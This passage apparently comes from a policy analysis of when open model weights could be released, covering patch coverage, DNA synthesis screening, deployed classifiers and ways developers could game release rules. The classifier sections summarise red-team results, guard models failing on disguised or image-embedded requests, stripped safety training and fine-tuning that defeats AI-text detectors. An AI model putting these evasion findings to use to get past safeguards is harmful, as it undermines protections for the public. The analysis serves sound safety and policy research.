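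Ee and Kraprayoon compare restricted access to a Covid-19 lockdown. China kept the virus out for about two years but did not get enough older people vaccinated, and many died when restrictions ended. The equivalent of vaccination would start with governments deciding which defenders need help most. AI developers, security companies and operators would then turn the models into tools that work in a hospital or a water plant, and engineers would install them on site. ARPA-H, a US health research agency, is already spending more than $40 million on automated patching for hospitals, including digital copies of hospital systems for testing. Ee and Kraprayoon think public money is needed because security companies earn little from such small and varied customers.

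The argument is based on how these organisations work, not on a measured comparison between defenders with and without help. It is weaker for software that the vendor updates automatically, because a hospital gets the fix without doing anything. Glasswing relies on this when it gives access to the makers of widely used software. The argument is stronger for medical equipment and industrial controls, where someone on site has to test the update and find a time to shut the machine down.

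Anthropic's August plan addresses the shortage of tools by putting Mythos 5 inside security products that hospitals and utilities already use. But a hospital that receives a list of suggested patches still needs staff to install them. Smaller organisations may also have lacked information. Quartz (2026) reports that lawmakers and others objected in May to limits on who could learn about Glasswing's findings, because the limits could disadvantage organisations outside the programme.

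These defenders could still be exposed when the milestone is met unless it covers them, but covering them could keep the weights closed for years if nobody pays for the work.

### How the denominator decides the result

Suppose a model finds a serious flaw in a remote-access program installed on 10,000 systems. Of these, 600 belong to 200 hospitals and water utilities, with three systems each, and the other 9,400 belong to ordinary businesses. After six months, 9,500 systems have the patch. The 500 that do not include 300 at the hospitals and utilities, spread across 120 of them. The vendor can see only 9,600 of the systems, and the other 400 are all unpatched.

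| What the rule counts | Patched | Total | Coverage | 95% milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems the vendor can see | 9,500 | 9,600 | 99% | Met |
| All systems | 9,500 | 10,000 | 95% | Met |
| Systems at hospitals and water utilities | 300 | 600 | 50% | Not met |
| Hospitals and water utilities with every system patched | 80 | 200 | 40% | Not met |

All four percentages are for the same day. A developer could truthfully announce 99 percent coverage while an attacker with the published weights was still able to break into 120 hospitals and utilities. The last row is probably the most relevant when an attacker needs only one way in, because patching two of a hospital's three systems would not keep the attacker out.

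More flaws make the problem worse. Suppose the model finds 20 flaws in the program and each patch is on 95 percent of systems. If the same systems miss every patch, 95 percent of systems have all 20, but if each patch misses a random set of systems independently, only 36 percent (0.95^20) do. A vendor can avoid most of this problem by putting all its fixes in one update, but a hospital runs programs from many vendors, whose updates arrive separately.

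Glasswing's own figures show the same effect. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, notes that the 97 fixes in May amounted to about 6 percent of the flaws Anthropic had reported but less than 1 percent of those it had found.

A usable milestone would need a separate threshold for each group of critical systems, with systems of unknown status counted as unpatched. It would also need a narrow definition of "critical", since the official US category of critical infrastructure includes shopping malls. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest starting from the federal government's list of national critical functions, such as supplying water and transmitting electricity. A certifier would still need records from thousands of operators, and the least prepared are probably also the least likely to have a complete list of their own systems.

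### Removing a whole class of flaw

Patch counts cover only flaws that someone has already found, while people can keep using published weights to find new ones. A different milestone would require maintainers to make an entire class of flaw impossible, and memory errors are the obvious candidate. In older languages such as C, a faulty program can write past the end of the space reserved for data or use memory it has already released, and an attacker can sometimes exploit either mistake to take control. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors.

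About two thirds of the roughly 95 CVE records (entries in a standard catalogue of software flaws) on the dashboard's public list are memory errors of these kinds. That share may not hold for all software, since it depends on which projects Anthropic scanned and which flaws are already public. But it suggests that rewriting old code could remove many flaws before anyone finds them. Anthropic says Mythos Preview can help with this, and part of a $35 million fund it announced in August is for making open-source projects resistant to whole classes of attack.

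Anyone can check which language an open-source project uses, so this milestone is easier to verify than patch coverage. Meeting it would still leave important flaws in place. The wolfSSL certificate flaw was an error in what the program checked, which is possible in any language. The list also includes a memory error in a Rust file in the network monitor Suricata. Such errors can happen because Rust lets programmers bypass some of its protections. Users would also have to install the rewritten software, so a certifier would again have to find out how many systems were still running the old version.

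## When could DNA synthesis screening count as updated?

A milestone for biological misuse would depend on far fewer organisations than one for software patches. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy paper by staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, counts roughly 200 companies worldwide that make gene-length DNA. Engineering a virus that could cause a pandemic almost always requires synthetic DNA, and gene-length DNA is hard to produce outside a specialised company. A company that refuses a dangerous order can still stop someone who has learned the laboratory work from a language model, because the model can't supply the DNA.

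A rule that delays release until DNA synthesis screening is "updated" could require better software, companies that pass tests, wider participation or a legal duty to screen. By late 2026 the software had improved, but in tests, companies still filled orders they should have questioned, and no US or EU law required screening across the whole market.

### How companies screen

DNA synthesis companies screen both the order and the customer. Software compares the ordered sequence, and the protein it would produce, with databases of known pathogens and toxins, as *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* outlines. The company also checks who the customer is and whether the stated purpose is plausible. If the software finds a match, the company investigates the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

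Checking sequences is cheap, and free tools exist, but checking customers costs more. IFP cites a study in which human review cost $14.04 per customer and an AI-assisted check cost $1.18.

Private organisations developed screening software for voluntary use in the mid-2000s, and the US government first issued guidance, also voluntary, in 2010 (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). Many large suppliers belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which has a common screening protocol. Gammack, an executive of a synthesis company, writes in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening is still largely an honor system. A company that skips the checks saves money and may win the order, so Gammack and others in the industry want enforceable rules.

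### What the 2025 study found

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that screening can adapt to AI. The researchers tested whether AI protein design tools could produce versions of dangerous proteins that screening software would miss. According to heise online's *Study*, they generated more than 75,000 variants with open-source AI and ran them through four commercial screening systems. Thousands got through, according to Microsoft's page on the study.

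The makers then updated their software. Donlon, writing for the engineering site GlobalSpec, reports that the updated tools caught 97 percent of the most dangerous sequences. This figure can't be compared directly with the earlier one, which is a count across all variants rather than a share of the most dangerous sequences.

We also don't know how many of the missed sequences would have been harmful, because the team relied on computer predictions and did not make the proteins. In a later laboratory study, researchers used the same kind of tools to make harmless stand-in proteins. Their results suggested that the tools may not yet be good enough to change a protein so much that updated software misses it, while still preserving its function.

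IFP dates the design tools to about 2023. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reports that screening companies shipped their fixes before the paper appeared in October 2025, so the fixes arrived within about two years of the tools. Shipping the fixes before the paper was published was a form of coordinated disclosure, which is also used for software flaws.

The researchers could keep the weakness secret while the companies repaired it, but they could not restrict access to the design tools, which were already public. A developer with a model in closed deployment could instead let screening companies test their software against the model's designs before anyone else can download the model.

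In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (July 2026), Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues retested the four updated tools on shorter pieces of DNA, which give the software less to compare. They used 5,505 sequences for dangerous proteins, mostly AI redesigns, and 1,036 for harmless ones. Two tools did about as well on pieces of around 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA) as on full-length sequences. The third missed too many dangerous pieces, and the fourth flagged too many harmless ones. Other versions of the third and fourth tools did better.

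The team scored each tool with Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if every label is correct and about 0 if the labels are no better than guesses. With TP and TN for dangerous and harmless sequences labelled correctly, FP for false alarms and FN for misses, it is

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

At 50 nucleotides, the tools scored between about 0.5 and 0.8. On this sample, a tool that caught 95 percent of the dangerous sequences and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the harmless ones would score 0.83, while one that caught 80 percent and wrongly flagged 20 percent would score 0.48. Both would meet a milestone that required only "a tool updated against AI designs."

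The retest probably overstates how well the tools work, because the team chose redesigned sequences that at least three of the four tools had already caught at full length. The results measure whether detection survives when the pieces get shorter, not how many designs would get through overall. Several members of the team also work for organisations that make screening software or sell DNA. Their help was necessary for the repair, but a certifier would want an independent test.

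Wittmann and colleagues expect screening by comparison with known sequences to fail if AI learns to design working proteins that barely resemble natural ones. Screeners would then have to switch to software that predicts what a protein does, and none was ready for use when they wrote. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, already think that AI agents may make many current screening protocols inadequate without further patches. The milestone would therefore have to name the model that the tools were tested against, which should be the one whose weights the developer wants to publish.

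### Do companies question the orders they should?

Even good screening software protects nobody if a company doesn't use it or ignores its warnings, and the only way to find out whether that is happening is to place an order. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that in 2006 a buyer obtained a fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier without adequate vetting. In 2025 Sentinel Bio staff had a short fragment of the Ebola virus genome sent to their shared office without being asked any questions. These are only two orders, so they show only that screening can still fail after nearly two decades of voluntary effort.

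IFP also cites a 2025 study suggesting that many suppliers shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate screening. Critics disputed its method, but three further studies, including one the paper's writers ran with an industry and research consortium, also found the industry's screening inadequate against a determined buyer. The researchers have not published these three studies, partly because the results would reveal specific weaknesses. Outsiders therefore cannot check how many companies they tested or what share failed, and must rely on people who raise and spend money to improve screening.

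Under the 2024 US rules, a supplier only had to declare that it screened, in a statement on its website or to its customer and the funding agency, as Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Providers* (2025) explains. Such a statement does not show how well the supplier screens. According to IFP, later tests showed that some companies that claimed to screen did not do it well enough.

IFP proposes that 90 percent of suppliers should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. A certifier would need a large sample to confirm this. If 18 of 20 randomly chosen companies (90 percent) passed, the 95 percent confidence interval would still run from about 68 to 99 percent. The market is small enough that the certifier might as well test every company, and more than once, because a company that questions one order may fill the next.

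### What share of the market screens?

*Competitive Compliance* (2026), by the US advocacy group ARI, cites an expert estimate that 20 percent of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened. Yet *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that outsiders can identify screening at only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers. Both can be true if large companies screen and many small ones don't, or don't advertise that they do.

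A milestone of "80 percent screened" might therefore be met already if it counts orders, but be far off if it counts companies. Companies are the better unit because someone with bad intentions can choose a supplier that doesn't screen, even if most ordinary orders go to suppliers that do.

IFP's target is for more than 80 percent of DNA synthesis companies to screen both orders and customers. The figure comes partly from a mathematical model in which someone trying to buy dangerous DNA may succeed, give up, get caught or try again. In the model, raising coverage from 10 to 20 percent achieves almost nothing, and the benefit grows quickly only above 50 to 60 percent. IFP describes 80 percent as a target and says there is no special threshold at that point.

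If the industry met both of IFP's targets, 80 percent of companies would screen orders and 90 percent of those would catch a dangerous one, so 72 percent of all companies would stop the order and 28 percent would fill it. IFP thinks this is enough because a buyer who cannot tell which companies screen risks a police investigation with every order. IFP compares this to LoJack, a hidden tracking device for cars. Car theft fell sharply in American cities that introduced it, although fewer than 2 percent of cars had one.

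IFP opposes public lists of the companies that screen, because attackers could use them to work out which suppliers to avoid. This is a problem for a release rule, since outsiders would need the same information to check whether the milestone had been met. A certifier could see the list in confidence and publish only the total, but everyone else would have to trust that total.

The location of suppliers also limits coverage. Of the companies that make gene-length DNA, 25 percent are in the United States, 33 percent in China and 11 percent in the EU. If every company except the Chinese ones screened, coverage would reach only 67 percent, so an 80 percent milestone is impossible without Chinese suppliers. China has no national screening policy, according to Mehta and Hopkins, although large suppliers such as BGI take part in the industry consortium. If an American developer adopted IFP's target,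 the timing of its release would depend partly on decisions by the Chinese government and Chinese companies.

American rules have some influence abroad. Buyers in the United States account for 30 to 40 percent of purchases. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that US rules could plausibly reduce risk in about half of global orders, because foreign suppliers want access to the American market. IFP knows of at least one German company that adopted a better screening tool so that its customers could qualify for US research grants.

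### The law in late 2026

The US government first made screening a condition of research money. White House OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) required recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy from suppliers that screened orders. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, the plan was to screen orders of 200 nucleotides or more from April 2025, and to lower the threshold to 50 in October 2026. The second stage would also have covered sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they come from no listed pathogen. Eleven days before the October 2026 deadline, Ram (2026) complained in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had still not issued the guidance companies needed to comply.

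By then the framework's future was already in doubt. In May 2025 President Trump had ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days. They issued the replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its main requirements:

- Recipients of federal life sciences funding may buy synthetic DNA, RNA and the machines that make them only from certified suppliers.
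- Suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with a tool that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. Each supplier also has to check who its customers are, report any order that the tool flags, and hold on to its records for eight years or more.
- NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test both tools and suppliers.
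- Violators can lose their funding at once and be ineligible for up to five years.

Official testing is the biggest improvement over the 2024 rules for anyone designing a milestone, because a certifier could use NIST's results instead of companies' own statements. But NIST's duties depend on available funding, and Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that the money will arrive in time for NIST to do its work (quoted in 王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, which relays a report in *Science*).

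The policy also leaves out privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. An estimated 25 percent of human pathogen research in the United States receives no federal money. A supplier that sells to both federally funded and private customers may decide to screen everyone, but one that sells only to private customers has little reason to.

Congress could close this gap. S. 3741, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026, would direct the Commerce Department to make all gene synthesis providers screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The House has a related bill, H.R. 10197. Neither bill had passed by mid-November, when NTI urged Congress to combine them and enact the result early in its next session.

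The Biotech Act that the European Commission proposed in December 2025 would go further than the US policy. It would require every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU to screen, with audits by member states and fines of up to 5 percent of annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027. The United Kingdom has had only voluntary guidance, since October 2024. New Zealand's bill has stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms.

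### How long each condition would take

The choice of condition would change the release date by years. The table assumes that a developer puts a model into closed deployment in November 2026.

| Condition for publishing the weights | State in late 2026 | Likely wait |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of the tested tools have updated them against AI-redesigned proteins | Done by October 2025, for design tools from about 2023 | None |
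| The new US policy is in full force | Phasing in until October 2027 | 11 months |
| The EU has adopted its screening law | Proposal | 2 to 14 months if adoption comes in 2027, plus any time before it applies |
| More than 80 percent of companies screen, and 90 percent pass realistic tests | IFP's target for 2030 | About three years or more |

A developer that chose the software condition could publish on the first day and truthfully say it had met a defense milestone. The last condition would protect people much better, but if open-weight models stay only months behind closed ones, other developers will probably have published comparable weights long before 2030.

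The US policy falls in between. Because it has a legal timetable, waiting for it would work much like a fixed delay of 11 months. The timetable may slip, though, since the delay in replacing the 2024 framework was longer than 11 months. A developer that chose this condition would therefore need to set a latest release date or accept a wait of unknown length.

### What screening leaves open

Some laboratories make their own DNA with benchtop synthesizers. The new US policy requires these machines to run only jobs that a verified screening tool has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. But according to Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, whom 王 quotes, the policy covers only new machines. It encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old ones but doesn't require this. IFP thinks that few machines are in use today and that building in controls now is much easier than adding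 them to thousands of machines later. Monrad and colleagues know of nobody who works on this problem full-time.

Short pieces of DNA are a second gap in screening. Up to five times as many companies make them as make gene-length DNA, and a short piece reveals less about what the buyer intends. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomes the US policy but criticises its lower limit of 50 nucleotides. Monrad and colleagues have concluded that screening gene-length orders is no longer enough by itself, because methods of assembling short pieces have improved. They set their own targets in June 2026 and were revising the strategy behind them within six months, so a milestone written in June would also have needed revision.

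Some biological harms require no ordered DNA. Gronvall points out that researchers can alter genetic material in many ways without synthesising it from scratch. IFP considers access to live pathogens a comparably important control point, and Sentinel Bio has started a programme on pathogen collections, contract laboratories and automated laboratories. A certificate for synthesis screening would cover none of these. Gronvall would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which help regardless of where a pathogen came from but would take much longer to count as complete.

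Finally, screening can get worse after the weights are out. Tools need updates as design methods improve, and somebody has to pay for them. The US policy calls for a review at least every four years, while AI developers release stronger models every few months. A future administration can also rewrite the policy, as the current one did with its predecessor's. A developer that waits for screening would have more reason to trust a statute with a budget for testing and updates than an executive policy that has just taken effect.

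## Can deployed classifiers serve as a milestone?

DNA synthesis companies can stop a dangerous order whichever AI model the customer used, because they run the screening themselves. Hosting companies, online platforms and email providers can also run their own classifiers, which are models that flag harmful requests or outputs. But when AI developers describe classifiers as a safeguard, they usually mean ones running on the developers' own servers. A milestone that requires deployed classifiers therefore has to specify who runs them.

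### Why the developer's own classifiers don't count

A classifier can work very well while the developer controls the model. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a two-stage system. The first stage is a probe, a classifier that uses little compute and monitors the model's internal activity during every exchange. It passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful second stage, which examines both sides of the conversation. Anthropic, which developed the system, reports that it refused 0.05 percent of harmless queries in one month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the previous version had raised the refusal rate for such queries by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic also reports that testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to get past the new system and found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts.

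But this classifier, like any filter outside the model, stops protecting anyone once the weights are public. Publishing it with the weights would help only honest operators. So a developer could meet a milestone of "0.05 percent false alarms" and still lose the classifier's protection by releasing the weights.

### Who can still see misuse after release

| Who runs the classifier | What it can see | What it cannot see |
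|---|---|---|
| Hosting companies | Requests to the models they host, and the answers | Models on users' own computers, and a customer's real purpose |
| Online platforms | Posts, images, videos and account behaviour | Anything that nobody posts there |
| Email and fraud systems | Messages, senders, links and payments | Preparation, and contact through other channels |
| DNA synthesis companies | The ordered sequence and the customer | Conversations with the model, and harms that need no ordered DNA |

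Hosting companies run open-weight models on their own hardware and sell access, so they come closest to replacing the developer's controls. They matter most for very large models, which few criminals could afford to run themselves. But if customers used versions without safety training, the hosts' classifiers would be nearly the only safeguard. Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism, writing in CTC Sentinel (2026), reports a test of 27 models on requests for help with terrorism. Third parties had removed the safety training from two versions, which complied with 89 and 100 percent of the requests. Hadley wants legal obligations to extend to hosting companies.

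The same test shows why intent is hard to judge from text. When the testers changed only the stated reason for a request, from causing harm to doing research, the models' compliance rose from 17 to 42 percent. The test measured the models' own refusals, but a host's classifier works from the same text and has no better means of detecting a customer's lie.

Some hosts also offer modes in which they retain no customer data, including Nebius, Fireworks, Together and Baseten, according to Saturn Cloud's *Inference Provider Comparison Report*, a vendor's survey. In these modes, a classifier can still block a request as it arrives, but nobody can later check what it missed.

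Many people run models themselves rather than through a host. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports that a scan with the company Censys found 175,108 publicly reachable machines running models through Ollama, a program for using models on one's own hardware. At least 201 had standard instructions that removed the model's guardrails. The machines were in 130 countries, with a little over 30 percent in China, according to The Hacker News (2026). No single government could therefore require all their owners to install a classifier. The scan missed machines that aren't exposed to the internet. But the most common models had only 8 to 14 billion parameters, so the count is little help in estimating how many people could run a frontier model at home.

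For images, platform classifiers often act too late. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk published by FAR.AI, relays the Internet Watch Foundation's observation that people who make sexual abuse images of children prefer open models because these run offline, with little chance of detection. A platform can flag such an image only if someone uploads it, which happens after the harm has begun.

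Deployed classifiers are a better milestone for fraud, because a scammer can write messages in private but must eventually send them to somebody, and a bank can stop a suspicious payment whoever wrote the message. They work worst as a milestone for hacking and biological weapons, since someone can use a downloaded model to search for software flaws or get laboratory advice without using any of these services. For those harms, patched software and DNA screening are more useful conditions for release.

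### How well classifiers perform on unfamiliar material

Even a host that installs a classifier may get much less protection than the classifier's advertised score suggests. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guard models, which are classifiers that screen text entering or leaving another model. Some missed too much unsafe content, others blocked too much safe content, and only a few balanced the two errors. When attackers disguised their requests, two of the best guard models scored below 40 percent on F1, a combined measure of detection and false alarms, for both the screened model's reasoning and its final answers. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), every guard model's accuracy fell by at least 6.5 percentage points on new prompts, and one fell from 64.8 to 24.1 percent.

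A classifier may also be unable to read the kind of content that carries the harm. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) tested two text-only classifiers on requests placed in images. Neither classifier blocked any of the 100 harmful requests, the 100 harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, or the 100 ordinary harmless requests. Both would get a perfect score under a milestone that specified only a false-alarm rate. When the requests were sent as text, the classifiers blocked harmful requests 87 and 80 percentage points more often than ordinary harmless ones. The gap between harmful requests and their harmless lookalikes was smaller, at 22 points for one classifier and 71 for the other. Whether a classifier passes can therefore depend on which harmless examples are used to test it.

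Fine-tuning a model can also make its posts harder for online platforms to recognise as AI-written. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) generated about 505,000 posts on 11 controversial topics. Under ideal conditions, with a detector trained on posts from the same model, accuracy was 99.9 percent for ordinary GPT-4o but 71.6 percent for GPT-4o fine-tuned on 2,000 real tweets. The accuracy of GPTZero, a commercial detector without such training, fell from 94.5 percent to about 50 percent, no better than guessing. Fine-tuning cost at most $26 per model.

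During closed deployment, a platform could train a detector on the model's posts, but this would not prepare the platform for versions that attackers later make in private. When Dawkins and colleagues trained detectors on posts from unmodified Llama models, accuracy on fine-tuned versions was only 50 to 56 percent. Watermarks, hidden signals that identify a model's output, would not reliably expose these versions either, because Casper and colleagues report that fine-tuning and other common changes can make watermarks undetectable.

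The experiment covers only short English posts and models from 2024. AI-written posts also aren't necessarily harmful, and Dawkins and colleagues recommend looking at how accounts behave and whether they act together as well. A fraud system that checks links and payments doesn't depend on recognising AI text either, so it should be less affected when attackers fine-tune a model.

### A classifier built from open weights

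Open-weight models can also be used for defense. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two classifiers fine-tuned from the company's open-weight gpt-oss models. An operator gives gpt-oss-safeguard a written policy and a piece of text, and it returns a judgment with its reasoning. The operator can change the policy by editing its text, whereas most classifiers learn a fixed policy from thousands of labelled examples and have to be retrained when it changes. Anyone can download gpt-oss-safeguard for free and run it without sending users' messages to OpenAI.

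The results for gpt-oss-safeguard are mixed. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger version scored 46.3 percent, compared with 32.5 percent for the model it came from, on a test that counts an answer as correct only if it is right under several policies at once. An operator with one policy would probably see fewer mistakes than that score suggests. On an older moderation test, both versions had an F1 score of 82.9 percent, but F1 doesn't show the balance between misses and false alarms. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, a classifier that catches 90 percent of the harmful items and wrongly flags 27 percent of the harmless ones would score 82.9, and so would one that catches 75 percent and wrongly flags 6 percent.

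OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that the model may be too slow and expensive to run on all content. Internally, the company uses small, fast classifiers to select content for a similar reasoning model to examine. In some recent launches, safety reasoning used up to 16 percent of total computing power. A small host competing on price may be unwilling to pay for that, especially if customers can move to a rival that doesn't screen.

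There are some signs of adoption. Discord and the safety organisation ROOST were among the tool's early testers, and Mozilla.ai's *gpt-oss-safeguard* page documents support for it in the company's guardrail library. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) added ready-made policies for protecting teenagers. The library support and policies make the tool easier to use, but a certifier would need to know how many hosts and platforms run it on live traffic.

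### Why a 95 percent detection rate may not be enough

Suppose a hosting company handles 10 million requests a day, 100 of which are seriously harmful. Its classifier catches 95 percent of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. Each day it flags 95 harmful requests and about 100,000 harmless ones, so about one in 1,050 flagged requests is harmful. If each flagged request takes two minutes to review, the company needs about 417 full-time reviewers to find the 95 harmful ones.

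In general, if *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

When *p* is tiny, the result depends mostly on *f*. The table keeps detection at 95 percent.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Real alarms | Reviewers needed, working eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 1 in 1,050 | About 417 |
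| 0.05% | 5,000 | 1 in 54 | About 21 |
| 0.001% | 100 | About half | About 1 |

The same classifier would look excellent in a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, because 99 percent of its alarms would be real even with the 1 percent false-alarm rate.

A second classifier that examines only the flagged requests can help. If it again catches 95 percent of the harmful ones and flags only 1 percent of the harmless ones, reviewers get about 90 real alarms and 1,000 false ones, which five people could check. This assumes that the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic because a harmless request that resembles a harmful one may fool both.

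The host could instead block every flagged request automatically. It would then need no reviewers, but at a 1 percent false positive rate it would wrongly refuse 100,000 requests a day. Some of those requests would come from defenders. For example, commercial models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack on its systems.

### A milestone that someone could test

For a model whose main added risk is large-scale fraud, the condition could read as follows. The numbers are illustrative.

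- **Operators:** the hosting companies that carry 90 percent of paid traffic to open-weight models, and the email providers that serve 90 percent of mailboxes in the countries covered.
- **Traffic:** every request and answer at the hosts and all incoming mail at the providers, including images, in a stated list of languages.
- **Error rates:** each operator flags at least 90 percent of fraudulent test items and at most 0.05 percent of ordinary harmless ones, with a separate limit for harmless lookalikes.
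- **Model:** the test items come from the model the developer wants to publish, including versions that the certifier has fine-tuned and not shown to the operators.

The rule has to cover every way of accessing a hosted model because moderation can vary between them. *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali et al., 2026) found systematic differences between models' web interfaces and their APIs, even when both supposedly offer the same model.

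The test should also count only the classifier's flags and exclude the model's refusals, because anyone with the weights can remove the refusals. *BioFirewall* (2026) makes a similar distinction for biological sequences, where a model's refusal doesn't show that it recognised a hazard.

Confirming that a classifier's false-alarm rate is at most 0.05 percent takes a large sample. If the classifier flags none of 6,000 harmless items, the certifier can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is within that limit. If it flags three, the certifier needs a sample of about 15,500 for the same confidence. The certifier can submit its own items, so hosts that keep no records can still take part.

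A pass would also go out of date as users and attackers change their behaviour. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested a monitor for changes in a classifier's inputs. The monitor detected 91.5 percent of the changes and raised false alarms in 5.6 percent of the control runs. An alarm could prompt a new test, but if the classifier fails that test after the release, its operator can only try to repair it while the model is in use.

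## How can each rule be gamed, and who could check it?

A technically sound test of patches, DNA suppliers or classifiers can still mislead if the person who chose it wanted a particular answer. A fixed delay is harder to manipulate because it needs no such test, but it still depends on which event starts it and which model it covers.

Some rules only forbid a developer to publish before a certain point, so it cheats by publishing early. Others, like the proposals for analog models and same-day release, require it to publish, so it cheats by publishing late, not publishing at all, or publishing something other than what it promised.

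### Starting the clock early

Suppose a rule lets a developer publish the weights 180 days after its first customer gains access. On 1 January the developer gives the model to one friendly company. On 1 May it gives access to 50 security teams, and on 30 June it publishes the weights. The developer has complied with the rule, but the security teams have had only 60 days with the model. At the baseline rates in Commey's race, this cuts their chance of a head start from 59 to 31 percent, even if attackers make no progress before May.

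Anyone can count the days since 1 January, but checking whether the January launch was real is much harder, because the developer holds the customer records and can truthfully say that a customer existed. Starting the delay at "public availability" doesn't solve the problem, because a developer could open the model to everyone in one small country, or set the usage limits so low that nobody can scan a large program with it.

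The clock could instead start when defenders on a published list confirm that they can use the model for their work. They would have no reason to want an early date, though some may want a late one. A security company that sells a product built on the closed model would lose an advantage on release day, so it might delay confirming. To prevent this, the clock could start two weeks after the developer offers working access, which would give defenders time to set up.

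### Which version has waited?

A developer reluctant to publish can claim that each new version restarts the wait. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026 and had reached Grok 4.7 by 21 September. At that pace, a six-month wait that restarted with every version number would never end. A developer eager to publish can start the wait with a weak version, then publish a stronger one under the same name when the wait ends.

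Something like this happened with Mistral Large 4, though there is no sign that anyone meant to deceive. On 6 October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead in open AI* that the French company had opened a preview of the model to developers and would release the weights on 27 October. The weights came out two days late, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. In the meantime, Mistral had given the model three more weeks of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. Its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work in a computer's command line, rose from 28 to 41 percent. Mistral announced the improvement, but anyone who had spent October preparing for the preview had prepared for a weaker model, and the stronger version apparently had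 no public trial before its weights came out.

Two provisions would prevent most of this. First, a version's waiting period would continue even if the developer launched another version. Second, a new version would need its own waiting period if it was stronger in the skill that motivated the delay. It would have to be compared with the version that went through the wait, not with the latest one, because small improvements add up. Under these provisions, Mistral could have published the preview version on 27 October and the improved one three weeks after customers first got access to it.

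On the day the delay starts, the developer could publish a hash of the weights, the kind of code that Anthropic records for unpublished flaws. If the weights it later releases match the hash, it already had that exact file on that date, which would help show that the released model is the promised one. Someone with access to the servers would still have to confirm that customers had been using that model.

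Hashes also fail when a developer makes a harmless change. MacCarthy's *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) said in August that Meta planned to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the release on 15 October and said the model had received additional safety training. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) treats the two models as the same, while Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026), citing SiliconANGLE, describes the open model as based on version 1.2. Either description is reasonable, but the extra training would change the hash, so a certifier would have to compare how the two versions behave.

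If a law required each developer to publish "an open-weight model" every year, a developer could comply by publishing a small model that nobody wanted. Muse Spark Open would also count, even though Meta's stronger Muse Wonder models stay closed, as Arab48 notes. Meta had not promised to open them. A rule that requires publication therefore has to name the model or set a minimum level of performance. A rule that only forbids early publication needs neither, because a weaker model is less useful to attackers.

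### What companies promised and what they published

Since 2024, several developers have announced that they would publish a model's weights, some with a date and some without.

| Model | Promise | Due | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 (xAI) | March 2024: within a week | 18 March 2024 | Published on 17 March 2024 |
| Grok 2 (xAI) | February 2025: "shortly" | No date | Grok 2.5 published in August 2025 |
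| OpenAI's open-weight model | July 2025: the following week, then postponed | Mid-July 2025, then no date | Published as gpt-oss in early August 2025 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | August 2025: in roughly six months | Late February 2026 | No sign of the weights |
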